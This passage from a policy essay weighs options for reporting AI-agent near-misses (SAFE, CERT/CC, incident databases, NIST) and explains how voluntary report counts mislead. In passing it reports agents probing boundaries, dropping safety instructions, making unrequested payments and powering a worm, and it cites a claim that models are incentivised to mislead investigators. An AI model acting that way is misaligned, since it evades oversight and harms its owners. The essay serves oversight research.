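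Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who expects near-misses to be the most valuable reports in SAFE. He argues that when an agent probes a boundary and fails, nobody publishes it, yet others who run similar systems need to know about that pattern of behaviour.

SAFE's deadlines would be hard for an amateur to meet. Cybersecurity Dive reports that members would have 72 hours to tell customers about a credible data exposure and four business days to report an incident to the exchange. A preliminary public report would follow within 30 days where appropriate, and an update on repairs within 90 days. SAFE also has no safe harbor. An Nvidia executive told Axios there had been "very little pushback", but companies with lawyers can accept that risk more easily than a hobbyist can.

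The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns against confusing incident reporting, which follows a particular event, with information sharing, which is continuous, reciprocal and dependent on trust. SAFE combines the two. Separating them could serve builders better by letting anyone read its warnings and report a near-miss without taking on a member's duties.

The draft says that no single vendor should control SAFE's findings, but many of the alliance's members sell AI or security products. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined by August. Without them, SAFE might be unable to compare a builder's trace with the model maker's records. The alliance does not appear to have started running SAFE by early December. The Open Secure AI Alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, has sections for requests for comments and for organisations that want to join.

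### Databases, coordinators and agent projects

The AI Incident Database is more independent than SAFE and already accepts events that nearly caused harm. But Wei and Heim argue that independent AI databases lack support from industry and government, and often lack the details needed to learn from an event. Most of the AI Incident Database's top contributors come from civil society. By contrast, a US directory of dam incidents draws on federal programmes, engineers, professional bodies and private collections. An AI database could seek similar partners, but to handle case D it would also need private storage for traces and analysts to examine them.

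CERT/CC already has analysts, a private platform and experience in dealing with suppliers who do not welcome its reports. It is also part of a university, so under the Ross bill NIST could choose it to maintain the national database. However, it may reject a report of a near-miss that involved no attacker, and few amateurs have heard of it.

An agent project is best placed to reach builders because its software is already on their computers. Consumers mostly report problems to whoever sold them the product, and for many builders the nearest equivalent is the project whose software they downloaded. But the project's maintainers would be judging default settings they chose themselves, such as the one that lets OpenClaw run commands without approval. The people running a user forum would be less defensive, but they could hardly keep a reporter's name secret.

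| Candidate | Independence | Legal powers | Money | Expertise | Reach among amateurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Good, unless its department starts issuing fines | None over companies under the bill | Depends on Congress | Standards and software flaws | Low |
| SAFE | Moderate | Only what members agree to | Members could afford it | Security | Low |
| AI Incident Database | High | None | Uncertain | Cataloguing | Low |
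| CERT/CC | Fairly high, though CISA sponsors its notices | None, but it can publish | Partly federal | Coordinating repairs | Low |
| Agent project or users | Low for maintainers, higher for users | None, but maintainers can change the code | Often volunteers | The software itself | High |

No candidate does well on everything, so it makes sense to divide the work. The agent software could offer a button that prepares a report, CERT/CC or a similar team could analyse it, and the public databases could publish the de-identified version. Wei and Heim describe a precedent in the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which takes reports of environmental damage, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea and passes each to the right agency, so callers do not need to know which one to contact.

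### Mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports

Even a well-run voluntary channel would miss events that companies prefer to keep quiet. CSET therefore proposes combining mandatory reporting of certain incidents by organisations, voluntary reporting of incidents outside those rules, and "citizen" reporting by the public, journalists and watchdogs. One authority would set minimum requirements that agencies and non-profits could adapt, so that reports from different sources would be comparable.

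CSET argues that each kind of reporting is inadequate alone. In healthcare, voluntary reporting missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. In cybersecurity, the US government moved from voluntary standards towards mandates in selected areas. CSET also wants an independent board to investigate the causes of significant incidents, as in transport, and suggests collecting technical data automatically.

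Wei and Heim's cases mostly support the combination. Mandatory reports from device manufacturers make up an estimated 90 percent of one central US Food and Drug Administration database. But companies exploit gaps in such rules. When state laws exempted breaches of encrypted data, companies did not report those breaches even when thieves had also taken the key. Extra reporters can fill some of these gaps. In a study of wildlife collisions with aircraft, air traffic staff supplied 7 percent of the FAA's reports and added information to another 7 percent.

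Mandatory reporting would help with home agents only indirectly, because their builders have no duty to report. But if a model maker had to disclose a failure, an analyst could check whether builders had noticed the same thing. CSET's other two categories, voluntary and citizen reporting, overlap for a builder, who is both the person running the system and a member of the public. Shambaugh is a clearer example of a citizen reporter because he was the target of someone else's agent. One form could serve both builders and people in his position.

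### Rules that cover agents and open models

Matias and Zhang would change which systems the rules cover. Their October 2026 memo responds to New York's RAISE Act, which defines frontier models by the money and computation used to train them. They argue that such thresholds cannot account for agents, whose risk also depends on their autonomy, their tools and where they operate. For example, the model in case D is far more dangerous with a logged-in browser than without one, although its training is the same.

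Small models can also be dangerous. Matias and Zhang cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running locally could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Since the models' makers cannot see such uses, Matias and Zhang want reports from the whole supply chain. In case D, that might include the model's maker, the site that hosts the file, the maintainers of the agent software and the author of the add-on that reads PDFs.

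Two other points in the memo matter for an amateur channel. It argues that the RAISE Act gives some parties reasons to avoid reporting, so it calls for infrastructure that makes reporting less burdensome and for strong rules on conflicts of interest. It also argues that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, gives models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators. That claim is sweeping, given how much models vary, but it supports relying on the log of tool calls over an agent's own account.

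The criticism of compute thresholds is convincing, but legal duties based on an agent's autonomy and tools would be harder to administer. A regulator can estimate the computation behind a model before release, whereas an agent's autonomy can change whenever its owner edits a setting. Such duties might also fall on hobbyists, who are the least able to comply. It would be better to place duties on companies that distribute models, agent software or add-ons commercially, and keep reporting voluntary for people at home.

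### The case against another inbox

There is a reasonable case against creating a channel for amateurs. Twelve prominent reporting systems already exist, but they are hard to find and rarely share reports. A thirteenth would make this worse unless it passed its reports on to the others.

The channel might also receive very few reports. If builders reported as rarely as hobby drone pilots, two analysts costing a total of $500,000 a year would handle about 70 reports annually, at roughly $7,100 each. At ten reports a day, the larger team would cost about $460 per report.

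The same money could pay programmers to add approval steps, stop commands and automatic logs to popular agent software. These features would protect people who have never heard of the channel, and the logs would keep recording while the owner is asleep. Justin Boitano of Nvidia told Axios that the "harness", another word for agent software, acts as a flight recorder because it sees everything the agent does.

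This is a strong argument for spending on defaults and logs first, but a weaker one against collecting reports. Maintainers can only fix hazards they know about, and one owner's logs help other owners only if somebody reads them. Many owners probably learned from Yue's post that a summary could discard a safety instruction.

A sensible compromise would be a two-year trial that adds a report button to one or two agent programs and pays for two analysts at an existing coordinator. If maintainers learned almost nothing new from the reports, the funder should stop and spend the money on safer software.

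### What voluntary reports can establish

NASA releases ASRS data with a warning that voluntary reports are not a random sample, as in *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Reports* (2026), a collection of 50 drone-related reports. ASRS receives several thousand reports a year of aircraft straying from their altitude, but these may be more than half of all such events or only a small fraction. Near-collisions may also seem more common in one area only because pilots there know about ASRS and are more willing to report them.

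According to NASA, the number of reports gives a lower limit on how many events occurred. If 881 pilots report straying off course in a year, at least 881 such events almost certainly happened.

Even this requires accurate reports of separate events. NASA may ask a reporter for more information, but it does not otherwise investigate the account. One pilot in the collection had a near-collision with what might have been a kite, and another hit either a drone or a bird. Reports about agents raise further doubts, because an owner may forget giving an instruction and a trace is easy to fake. An analyst therefore has to check for forgeries, duplicates and misunderstandings before treating fifty reports of unrequested payments as fifty events.

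A rise in reports is harder to interpret. In a simple model,

reports = near-misses × share of builders who know the channel × share of those who report.

Suppose a popular article triples the number of builders who know about the channel:

| | Near-misses | Know the channel | Report if they know | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10,000 | 5% | 20% | 100 |
| Year 2, agents unchanged | 10,000 | 15% | 20% | 300 |
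| Year 2, agents safer | 8,000 | 15% | 20% | 240 |

Reports triple in the second row because of awareness alone. In the third row, near-misses fall by a fifth but reports still more than double, and a newspaper could easily describe the increase as a surge in dangerous behaviour.

Rankings of models have the same problem. Suppose that, over the same number of runs, model X causes 2,000 near-misses and model Y causes 4,000. If 15 percent of X's users and 3 percent of Y's know about the channel, and a fifth of the users who know about it report their near-misses, the channel will receive 60 reports about X and 24 about Y, making X look two and a half times as dangerous as Y when it is actually safer.

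Small counts also vary by chance. If a channel receives an average of 70 independent reports a year, its total in any one year will usually fall between about 53 and 87 (70 ± 2√70), so a rise from 70 to 80 would be weak evidence of a real increase.

Analysts can sometimes estimate the total number of near-misses, including those they never saw, by comparing two sources. Suppose the channel receives reports of 70 near-misses, a separate search of public posts finds 50, and 5 appear in both. If the sources are independent, the total is about 70 × 50 ÷ 5 = 700. They probably are not, because someone with a dramatic story is more likely both to post it and to report it. That would inflate the overlap and make 700 too low.

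Controlled tests are a better source of failure rates than voluntary reports. A laboratory can give several models the same dummy mailbox and payment page, run each model a thousand times and count the failures. It can use voluntary reports to decide what to test.

Reports can also reveal a new type of failure, and one good report may be enough to do so. In one from NASA's collection, a recreational drone pilot found that their usual airspace app had shut down and that its link to the FAA's website led to an error page. The pilot relied on a chart instead and flew over a restricted area that the chart did not show. Somebody can repair that link without knowing how many pilots followed it.

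Such accounts also make good warnings and teaching examples. Another recreational pilot thought that unlocking the drone's geofence, the manufacturer's software barrier around restricted airspace, was enough to permit a flight there. A builder could make a similar mistake by assuming that an agent has permission to do whatever its software allows.

A drop in reports after a fix is weak evidence that the fix worked, because people may stop reporting a problem once they read that somebody has fixed it.
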